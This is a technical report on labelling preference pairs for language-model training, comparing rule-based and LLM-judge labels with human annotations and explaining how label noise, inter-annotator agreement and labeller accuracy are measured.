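# Programmatic preference labels compared with human labels, and how label noise is measured

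## Preference data, programmatic labels and label noise

Preference data consists of judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. AI developers use it in the later stages of training a language model to bring its responses closer to what people want. Much of this data comes from paid annotators, who are expensive. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, for deliveries that might run over six weeks. In programmatic labelling, a rule or program, rather than an annotator, decides which response is better, at almost no cost per item. The resulting labels also contain errors, which differ from the ones people make.

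### One pair, and what a model learns from many

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that says which response is better. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. One response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the constraint throughout. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and ignores it. The label marks the first poem as "chosen" and the second as "rejected". Lambert got both poems from GPT-4.5-Preview by sending the request once with the letter constraint and once without it. Nobody has to compare the poems to label this pair, so the label is programmatic, meaning that a rule or program assigns it without a person looking at that item.

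The label "chosen" only means that a response is better than the alternative. Both responses in a pair can be wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. The label is also coarser than what annotators often record. Some early projects had annotators mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but used only which response they preferred for training.

Developers turn a pile of such pairs into a better model in two main ways. The older way goes through a reward model, a model that gives any response a score. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

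$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

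Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the best possible solution to that reinforcement learning problem fixes the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when one subtracts one score from another, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores:

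$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

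Neither loss accounts for where a label came from or whether it is correct. Under both methods, a pair's weight in the gradient grows with the probability the model currently gives to the *rejected* response being better. Label errors therefore get the most weight on easy pairs, where the model already strongly favours the better response. If it favours that response by a reward gap of 2, for example, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped label has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

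### Four kinds of programmatic label

Text rules label pairs by surface features of the responses. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses rules that favour the response that is longer, contains more numbers, is harder to read, or has fewer words from a list of offensive terms. Each rule is a labelling function, which takes two responses and either picks one or abstains, for instance because both have the same count. Its coverage is the share of pairs it labels. A length rule has high coverage, but on the goldfish pair it wrongly picks the free poem, which has 50 words, over the g poem, which has 39.

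A program can also label a pair by which model wrote each response, ignoring the text. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt gives the better response. They generated responses with five set-ups of the LLaMA model, from 30 billion parameters down to 7 billion, and ranked the responses by set-up. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used a simpler version, in which a 3-billion-parameter model's response is always preferred to that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both groups acknowledge that the assumption fails on some prompts. A rule based on size can't label the goldfish pair, because the same model wrote both poems.

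Written policies need a language model to apply them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI system that splits a long policy on unsafe requests into small yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Rules then sort responses into ideal, less good and unacceptable, depending on what the policy requires for that type of request. OpenAI used the resulting score directly in reinforcement learning, but a ranking like this can also label pairs. An LLM judge, by contrast, is a language model asked in a single question which of two responses is better. Mu and colleagues split the policy up because, in their experience, language models classify more accurately when the question is narrow.

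Executable checks need no judgement at run time. In mathematics, a program compares each final answer with the known solution and ranks a correct response above an incorrect one. For the goldfish prompt, a few lines of code can split each poem into sentences and check the first letters. Such a check is very reliable for the property it tests, but it doesn't measure the poem's quality.

Labelling by rule predates its use on preferences. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced labelling functions for tasks such as finding gene-disease links in scientific papers. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) built the approach into a complete system, and Hauptvogel and colleagues later applied it to preference pairs. The approach is a form of weak supervision, which means training on labels from several cheap, error-prone sources. A statistical "label model" merges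 these labels into one probable label per item.

### What counts as label noise

Label noise is the probability that the observed label differs from the true one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write it as $\rho(x) = P(r \neq r^* \mid x)$, where $r$ is the observed label, $r^*$ the true label and $x$ the item. The dependence on $x$ is important because two datasets with the same average error rate can affect a model very differently, depending on how $\rho$ varies from item to item.

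The mildest case is random label noise, where every label flips with the same probability $\eta$, below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why learning survives it. A model with true error rate $e$ disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of

$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,e$$

which goes up whenever $e$ goes up. With 20% of labels flipped, a model that errs on 10% of items disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one that errs on 30% disagrees with 38%. The better model still looks better. The gap between the two has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so it takes more data to see it, but more data does solve the problem.

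In the next case, the flip rate depends on the class, or true label. This matters most for labels on single responses. A maths checker that compares only final answers will pass some responses with broken reasoning but may rarely fail a sound one, so its "good" labels are less reliable than its "bad" ones. The distinction mostly disappears for pairs, where the classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". Whoever builds the dataset can shuffle the order after labelling, which averages the two flip rates into one. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows formally that class-dependent noise in pairs is equivalent to noise with a single flip rate, as long as the noise does not depend on the item.

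Preference noise usually depends on the item, and sometimes it is higher on harder items. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), who work on simulated driving and control tasks, point out in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that an evaluator may easily tell apart two very different behaviours but struggle with two similar ones. If the flip rate is below one half on every item, a model that gets every pair right still fits the noisy labels best.

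Systematic label noise is worse than random noise because its errors follow a feature of the item, so a model can learn them. For example, two sets of labels might each be wrong on 20% of pairs, one at random and the other because a rule always prefers the longer response. A model with perfect judgement agrees with 80% of the labels in either set. But a model that has learned only to prefer longer responses agrees with all of the rule's labels, so training on them will favour it, and more labels from the same rule make this more certain. The overall error rate doesn't show that the rule is always right when the longer response is better and always wrong when the shorter one is. Diochnos names heuristic rules and automated systems such as Snorkel among the labelling methods that can be both noisy and systematically biased.

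Applied work uses other names for the same three-way split, and they are easy to mix up. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses "completely at random" for uniform flips, "at random" for noise that depends on the class, and "not at random" for noise that depends on the item's features.

Human labels are evidence about $r^*$, and they too can be systematically wrong. Mu and colleagues report that in one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators ranking responses to users who had mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

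There may also be no $r^*$ to find. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two datasets in which several annotators had labelled each pair. Not counting mild differences of opinion, annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned each disagreement one or more causes. Differences in length and detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or weighed differently, played a part in only 14% and 24%. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. It's hard to see how preferring either response could be a factual error.

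*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. It assumes the true preference is for the practical one and counts choices of the other as noise. Zhang and colleagues reject that assumption because most of the disagreement they found was individual taste. Anyone scoring programmatic labels can avoid this problem by deciding what $r^*$ stands for before counting errors. It could be the majority choice of a particular group of people, the verdict that a written policy implies, or the outcome of a test. The same label can be wrong under one of these and right under another. For example, Lambert considers the free goldfish poem the weaker of the two even apart from the missing g's, but a reader who prefers it is mistaken only if the task was to follow the instruction.

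### Three meanings of "comparable quality"

The claim that programmatic labels are as good as human labels can mean any of three things: the labels agree with human judgments item by item, a reward model trained on them predicts human choices on new pairs as well as one trained on human labels, or the final language model behaves as well as one trained using human labels. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others.

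Labels can agree poorly with people and still train a good reward model if there are many labels and the errors are close to random, because the errors largely cancel. Labels can also agree well with people and train a poor reward model. For example, a rule that abstains on every difficult pair can score high agreement on the rest, but the reward model is then trained without any difficult pairs. Labels can also be right nine times in ten but have all their errors in the same direction, in which case the reward model learns that bias too.

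The link between a reward model's quality and the final model's behaviour is just as weak. Reward models are usually scored on accuracy, the share of pairs they put in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee effective training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ noticeably among the responses that the language model is likely to produce. If a reward model ranks all of those responses correctly but scores every one between 0.50 and 0.51, its accuracy is 100%, but training against it makes very little progress. Malik and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also warn about reward models that started from a different base model than the one being trained, or that learned from different prompts.

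A trained model can also behave better than its labels would suggest. Geng and colleagues argue that a model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, even when both are worse than what it could write itself. If the larger model's responses are better on average, training on the pairs moves the model in a useful direction overall, even though the smaller model did better on some prompts. The size of this effect depends on which responses went into the pairs, and an agreement score doesn't measure that.

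## Scoring a labeller against human judgement

The most direct way to judge a labeller, whether a length rule, an LLM judge or a new annotator, is to count how often its labels match people's choices on the same pairs. Methods that estimate errors without human labels rely on assumptions that only a human sample can check. Counting matches takes a few hundred pairs with a few votes on each. Interpreting the result is harder because people often disagree. A labeller that matches one person on 70% of pairs could be mediocre or close to perfect, depending on how reliable that person is.

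### Drawing the sample and collecting votes

An auditor should draw pairs at random within groups, or strata, and not from the whole dataset at once. For programmatic labels the useful groups are the rule that produced the label and the topic of the prompt. A rule that supplies 2% of the labels would get about 10 pairs in a plain random sample of 500, too few to show whether it works. With strata, the auditor can draw 100 pairs per rule and then weight each group's accuracy $\hat p_s$ by its share $w_s$ of the dataset:

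$$\hat p = \sum_s w_s\, \hat p_s, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\sum_s w_s^2\, \frac{\hat p_s(1-\hat p_s)}{n_s}}$$

Suppose one rule supplies 90% of the labels and is right on 85 of its 100 sampled pairs, while another supplies the remaining 10% and is right on 55. Weighted by each rule's share of the labels, overall accuracy is 82%. Pooling the 200 pairs without weights would give 70%.

The auditor can measure coverage without a sample by running each rule over the whole dataset and counting the pairs it labels. Coverage should appear with every accuracy figure, because accuracy describes only the pairs a rule labels. Human votes on some pairs where the rule abstained are also useful. If people agree with each other much less on those pairs than on the labelled ones, the rule has mostly labelled easy pairs.

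Annotators should vote without seeing the programmatic label, since it could sway their choice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), people and GPT-4 both compared responses. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them the model's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

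The order of the two responses should vary at random between annotators. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), about nine people rated each response to 100 prompts, some as text and some as speech, and they tended to rate the second response higher. Random order turns that bias into random noise. Asking for a comparison also works better than asking for two separate scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, each expert's ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when experts compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one by one. Scoring did worse partly because some experts used the extremes of the scale for 10% of items and others for 81%.

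Three votes per pair are a reasonable minimum because they produce a majority and show how much people disagree, but that majority is still not very reliable. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. For text it was 0.24 for a single rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine. The standard formula for averaging $k$ raters, $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, gives 0.49 for three raters and 0.61 for five.

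The number of pairs sets the margin of error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a labeller with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±7.8 points with 100 pairs, ±3.5 with 500 and ±2 with about 1,540. Each accuracy figure needs its own sample, so an auditor who wants ±3.5 points for each of four rules needs 500 pairs per rule, or 2,000 in total.

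The formula fails when pairs are related, for instance because ten of them share a prompt. The auditor can solve this with a bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times with replacement, keeps related items together, and takes the margin from the spread of results. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark built from matched pairs of situations, redrew whole pairs 5,000 times for this reason. Annotators who label many pairs create a similar problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computed its averages twice, once with equal weight per pair and once with equal weight per annotator, and the results differed by less than one point.

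### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement, written $g$ below, is the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. When the order of the responses is shuffled, each labeller picks the first one about half the time, so $P_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2g - 1$. Agreement of 65% therefore gives a kappa of 0.30, and 80% gives 0.60.

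Allowing ties changes the conversion from agreement to kappa. With three equally common labels, $P_e$ is one third, so the same 65% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports 66% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 for a three-option version of MT-Bench, which matches this calculation.

Their kappa is Fleiss' version, which handles more than two annotators. For each item $i$ with $N$ votes, of which $n_{ij}$ went to option $j$, it computes the share of voter pairs that agree:

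$$P_i = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

With three votes, $P_i$ is 1 for a 3–0 result and one third for a 2–1 result. The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $P_o$, and $P_e$ comes from the overall proportions of the labels. Every item needs the same number of votes.

Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have that restriction. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

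$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated with missing votes, and the auditor can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For example, a disagreement between "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" can count for less than one between "A is better" and "B is better". With two annotators and no missing votes, alpha and kappa are nearly equal.

In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, two annotators compared the efficiency of agents' runs on 23 pairs without seeing a formula's verdicts. The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of pairs (kappa 0.66), but the formula agreed with one of them on only 52% (kappa 0.18) and with the other on 61% (kappa 0.38). Adding the formula as a third rater cut alpha from 0.66 to 0.41. With 23 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of 17 to 20 points, so the size of the gap between human-human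 and formula-human agreement is very uncertain.

Kappa can be zero even when annotators almost always agree. Two annotators in PairPref agreed on 99.5% of 200 judgements with a kappa of exactly zero. This happens when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other departs from it once. The agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is then also 99.5%, so kappa is zero. Labels for shuffled preference pairs are rarely that lopsided, but shuffling causes another problem. If the data records "left" or "right" instead of which response won, two people who prefer the same response but saw the pair in opposite orders get opposite labels. Broukhim and colleagues computed alpha on such raw labels and got 0.03 for text and 0.01 for audio. The auditor has to convert positions back into responses before computing agreement.

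Researchers often describe kappa values with words such as "fair" or "substantial", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that they don't agree on the thresholds. Readers learn more from raw agreement and one chance-corrected figure, each reported with a confidence interval.

### How often people agree with each other

Two people comparing the same pairs of responses usually agree on 60% to 80% of them. Much of the evidence comes from early projects that trained models on human choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) employed labellers to compare summaries. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected Anthropic's HH dataset for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, or the more harmful one when they were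 trying to provoke bad behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, screened its labellers with a test and later hired a second group without one. *Aya Model* (2024) collected repeat ratings of 100 prompts in several languages, and *TaP* (2025) had people label 300 pairs, with ties allowed.

| Source | What people compared | Agreement between people |
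|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries | 72% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chat responses (HH) | 63% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Responses to instructions | 72.6% (screened labellers), 77.3% (unscreened) |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | MT-Bench conversations | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |
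| *Aya Model* | Multilingual responses | 67.4% on average, from 57% (Serbian) to 77% (Russian) |
| *TaP* | Responses, ties allowed | close to 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | weighted kappa of 0.27 and 0.39 |

Broukhim and colleagues, who quote the 63% figure for HH, warn against comparing such percentages across studies. One reason is that agreement depends as much on how hard the pairs are as on who labels them. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same model. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and about 95% of those they had discussed.

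Measured human agreement also depends on how it is counted. For MT-Bench alone, published figures run from 53% to 83%. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports 53% from about seven annotations per response, with only 16.6% of cases unanimous. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% agreement but an alpha of only 0.48. Balanced two-way labels with that much agreement would give an alpha of 0.65, so the labels were probably unbalanced or the two figures treat ties differently. An agreement figure is close to useless as a benchmark for a new labeller unless its rule for ties is also reported.

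People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 10 participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but a good part of the disagreement between two people may come from choices that neither would repeat.

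### The ceiling on measured agreement

If human votes are unreliable, even a perfect labeller will sometimes disagree with them. A simple model shows how much. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each person finds it with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$g_h = a^2 + (1-a)^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2g_h-1}}{2}$$

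Human agreement of 65% implies that each person is right about 77% of the time. A perfect labeller would match one of these people exactly when that person is right, so the ceiling for a labeller is agreement on about 77% of pairs, well above the 65% that people reach with each other.

A labeller with accuracy $q$ matches one person with probability $g = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{g + a - 1}{2a - 1}$$

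If a single annotator is right on $a$ = 77.4% of pairs, a labeller that matches single annotators on 70% of pairs is right on about 86.5%. Its match rate is only slightly higher than the 65% at which annotators match each other, but it makes less than two thirds as many errors as an annotator.

*Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on a German version of MT-Bench. On the first turn of each conversation, people agreed with each other on 56% of comparisons and with GPT-4 on 39%. Because people disagreed, the highest rate any judge could reach was 59%, based on how often the human majority matched individual people. GPT-4's 39% is closer to that limit than to 100%, but it still looks poor.

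The conversion magnifies uncertainty. The estimated accuracy of the labeller with 70% agreement would be 91% if human agreement were 62% instead of 65%, and 83% if it were 68%. The sample sizes above assume that the auditor can check labels against a trusted sample, a small set of items labelled with special care. If each label is instead checked against a single ordinary vote, measuring an accuracy of 80% to within ±3.5 points takes about 2,300 pairs instead of 500, before allowing for any uncertainty in $a$.

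A majority vote is a better reference, but the human baseline should then also be measured against a majority vote. If each person is right 77.4% of the time, a majority of three is right 87% of the time. A labeller as accurate as one person matches that majority on 70% of pairs, while two people match each other on only 65%. Comparing 70% with 65% makes the labeller look more accurate than a person, even though they are equally accurate.

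He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this mismatch in studies of LLM judges for software engineering, where people rate code and its documentation on a scale. On code readability, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median human rating, compared with 0.23 among the people. But when the researchers held out one person at a time and compared them with the median of the others, people scored 0.40. Three later models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored significantly below this held-out baseline on all nine of the study's overall comparisons. The studies used ratings rather than preference pairs, but the arithmetic behind the mismatch is the same.

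The summarisation data offers a rough check on the independence assumption. Individual labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three labellers raised this to 77%. With the published agreement rates as inputs, the model predicts 79% for the majority. The 2-point shortfall could arise because people tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, but the 4-point margin on the researchers' agreement could also explain it.

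### When people and labellers share errors

The ceiling formula can greatly overestimate human accuracy when people's errors aren't independent. Suppose that on 20% of pairs everyone wrongly prefers the longer response, and that on the other 80% each person is independently right 90% of the time. Two people then agree on $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.82 = 85.6\%$ of pairs, and the formula puts their accuracy at 92%, although it is actually 72%.

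The effect on labellers' scores is worse. A perfect labeller would match one of these people on 72% of pairs, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 76%. A labeller with the same bias toward length and no other fault would match on 92% and get an estimated accuracy of almost 100%, although it is right on only 80%. The audit would therefore pick the biased labeller over the perfect one. More votes wouldn't help, since everyone votes the same way on the pairs where length misleads them.

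Programmatic labellers can have the same biases as human annotators. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer responses got higher ratings, more so for text than for speech. Lambert lists other biases that annotators share, including judging a response by its opening words, favouring certain formatting and rewarding flattery. A rule that favours longer responses has the first bias by design, and an LLM judge may have learned several of them from human data.

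The formula also overestimates people's accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. If people are right 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 55% on the other half, their average accuracy is 75%. Two people would agree on 70.5% of pairs, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 82%.

In *TaP*, people agreed with each other on close to 80% of pairs, which implies a ceiling of about 89% on a labeller's agreement with one annotator. One LLM agreed with one of the annotators on 90.33% of pairs, so the formula would give it an impossible accuracy of 102%. Shared bias is one possible cause. Others are the tie option, which the two-label formula doesn't allow for, and the fact that 90.33% is the highest of several results.

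James notes that high agreement shows that people apply a standard consistently, but that it can also come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. The auditor therefore needs some evidence besides the votes. The auditor can split the sample by a suspect feature, such as length. If a labeller agrees with people on 90% of the pairs where people chose the longer response and on 40% of the rest, it is mostly measuring length. The auditor can also use a trusted sample, for which experts check facts, run code and settle disputes by discussion.

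*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used several methods to relabel pairs that already had human-verified labels. People working without AI tools matched the verified labels on 81% of objective tasks and 76% of subjective ones. An LLM alone matched 75% and 63%. An LLM guided by human labels reached 87% and 77%, and giving it similar labelled examples raised this to 93% and 84%. The unaided annotators thus matched the verified label about four times in five, close to the 77% accuracy that the formula derives from 65% agreement. The guided LLM's higher scores are a reason not to treat an annotator's unaided vote as the upper limit of quality, at least for mathematics and code.

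### Disagreement that isn't error

For many pairs, it is wrong to count a minority vote as a mistake, as this report has done so far. Zhang and colleagues found that taste caused far more of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 than error did, and that unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth. For example, one prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes the database software in the first person, and the other prints a command prompt as if it were the server. Both are fair readings of the request. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of those in HelpSteer2, at least one annotator considered the first response significantly better and at least one other considered the second significantly better.

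On a pair like this, $a$ is the share of people who side with the majority, not a measure of accuracy. If 65% of people prefer the first response, two people chosen at random will agree 54.5% of the time, and no single label can match the preference of more than 65% of people. Careful relabelling can't raise the ceiling here, because extra votes only give a better estimate of the split.

Majority labels hide disagreement between annotators, and models trained on them don't recover it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 scores and measured the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair. The average difference was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called the pair a tie. Where annotators strongly disagreed, it was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties. A model tuned on those rewards would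 learn to favor the response one side preferred, as though everyone agreed.

An auditor can distinguish differences in taste from careless labelling by asking some annotators to judge the same pairs again. Annotators who repeat their own choices but disagree with each other have different tastes, while those who contradict their earlier choices are guessing or don't have a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes using an annotator's inconsistency as a sign of whether a recorded preference is real.

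When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, it is better to score a labeller against the split in their votes than against the majority choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the fraction of annotators who prefer each response as a "soft label" instead of recording only the winner. If a labeller outputs probabilities, the auditor can then score it by the average squared difference between its probability and the vote share. A labeller that gives 95% to a response that 55% of people prefer agrees with the majority but scores poorly on this measure. Many preference datasets are hard to use this way because they have just one vote on most pairs.

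Reporting results separately for pairs on which people agreed and pairs on which they split is misleading when the same votes are used to sort the pairs and to score the labeller against people. He and colleagues show this with code summaries. On summaries where all three raters gave different scores, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median rating, while human agreement was near zero. This lead doesn't show that the model is better than a person, because the researchers picked those items for the raters' disagreement, which guarantees low agreement among those raters but not for anyone else. When they put a held-out person in the model's role and let the other two raters define the disputed items, the person had a lead of about the same size. The remedy is to sort pairs with one set of annotators and score them with another.

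### Testing whether a labeller can replace an annotator

An agreement score doesn't say whether a labeller is good enough to use. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues turns this into a yes-or-no decision by asking whether the labeller represents a group of annotators at least as well as its own members do. It needs at least three annotators who label the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows for preference pairs:

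1. Hold out one annotator. On each pair, compute the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the labeller, and the share who agree with the held-out person.
2. Count the pairs on which the labeller does at least as well as the person, and call their share $\rho^f$. Count the pairs on which the person does at least as well as the labeller, and call their share $\rho^h$. Draws count towards both.
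3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$ with a one-sided paired t-test. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human labels.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The labeller passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the labeller does better than the held-out person on 20 of 100 pairs, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.80. With no allowance ($\varepsilon = 0$), this 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test statistic is $-2.5$ and the labeller wins.

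Whether a labeller passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the alternative is crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. At 0.2, with 100 pairs and a similar number of draws, a labeller can be about 10 points behind the person and still win. Anyone reporting a pass should state the $\varepsilon$ they used.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. At least one model passed with some form of prompting on every dataset except MT-Bench, a preference dataset tested with three experts and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of items and did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77%, but without examples or special prompting it didn't beat any of the three experts.

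This test doesn't work on many preference datasets, because each annotator labels only a few pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for many labels per annotator. It redraws the items many times with replacement, picks three human votes per item, and swaps one of the three for the labeller's vote. It then compares alpha for the all-human panel, $R_h$, with alpha for the mixed panel, $R_m$. The labeller passes if $R_m + 0.1(1-R_h)$ exceeds $R_h$ in at least 95% of the redraws. MultiPref has a human alpha of 0.28, for example, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to about 0.21. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12.

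Across 20 datasets, models passed the test in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. One dataset of photographs had known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

About 100 items were often enough, but Omar and colleagues found that more are needed with two-way labels and few votes per item. Preference data usually has both. They also advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. The margin grows as people disagree more, and in simulations a labeller that guessed at random began to pass once alpha fell to 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2, including ones for images, video and speech.

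Both tests can also score labellers that aren't language models, such as a length rule, but the result then applies only to the pairs the rule covers. Neither test can reliably find errors that people share, because both reward agreement with people. In the alternative annotator test, a labeller that always reproduces the majority vote gets a perfect score, even when the majority is wrong.

A labeller can also pass the test without reflecting a minority's views. When Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views, a labeller that followed the larger group usually passed. If the labels are meant to serve both groups, Omar and colleagues recommend running the test within each one. This requires at least three votes per pair from each group.

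## Labels from simple text rules

Text rules are easy to audit because anyone who reads the code can see why a pair got its label. But they are not very accurate. In the experiments below, sets of rules matched human labels on only 53% to 72% of pairs. Hauptvogel and colleagues tested text rules on four preference datasets, and their procedure is a good template for building a set of rules.

### Finding features and writing the rules

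The work starts with a labelled sample and a search for features that differ between chosen and rejected responses. Hauptvogel and colleagues compared five numerical features:

- length
- reading ease, a score based on the length of sentences and words
- lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total
- the count of numbers
- sentiment, which a program scores with a word list

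On all four datasets, the chosen responses were on average longer, harder to read, less varied in vocabulary and more positive, and they contained more numbers.

A feature's average can differ significantly between preferred and rejected responses even when the feature is of little use for labelling. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dataset, the difference in length was significant (p < 0.01), but a rule that favours the longer response was right on only 52% of the pairs it labelled. The sample had about 14,500 pairs, enough for a tiny difference to be statistically significant.

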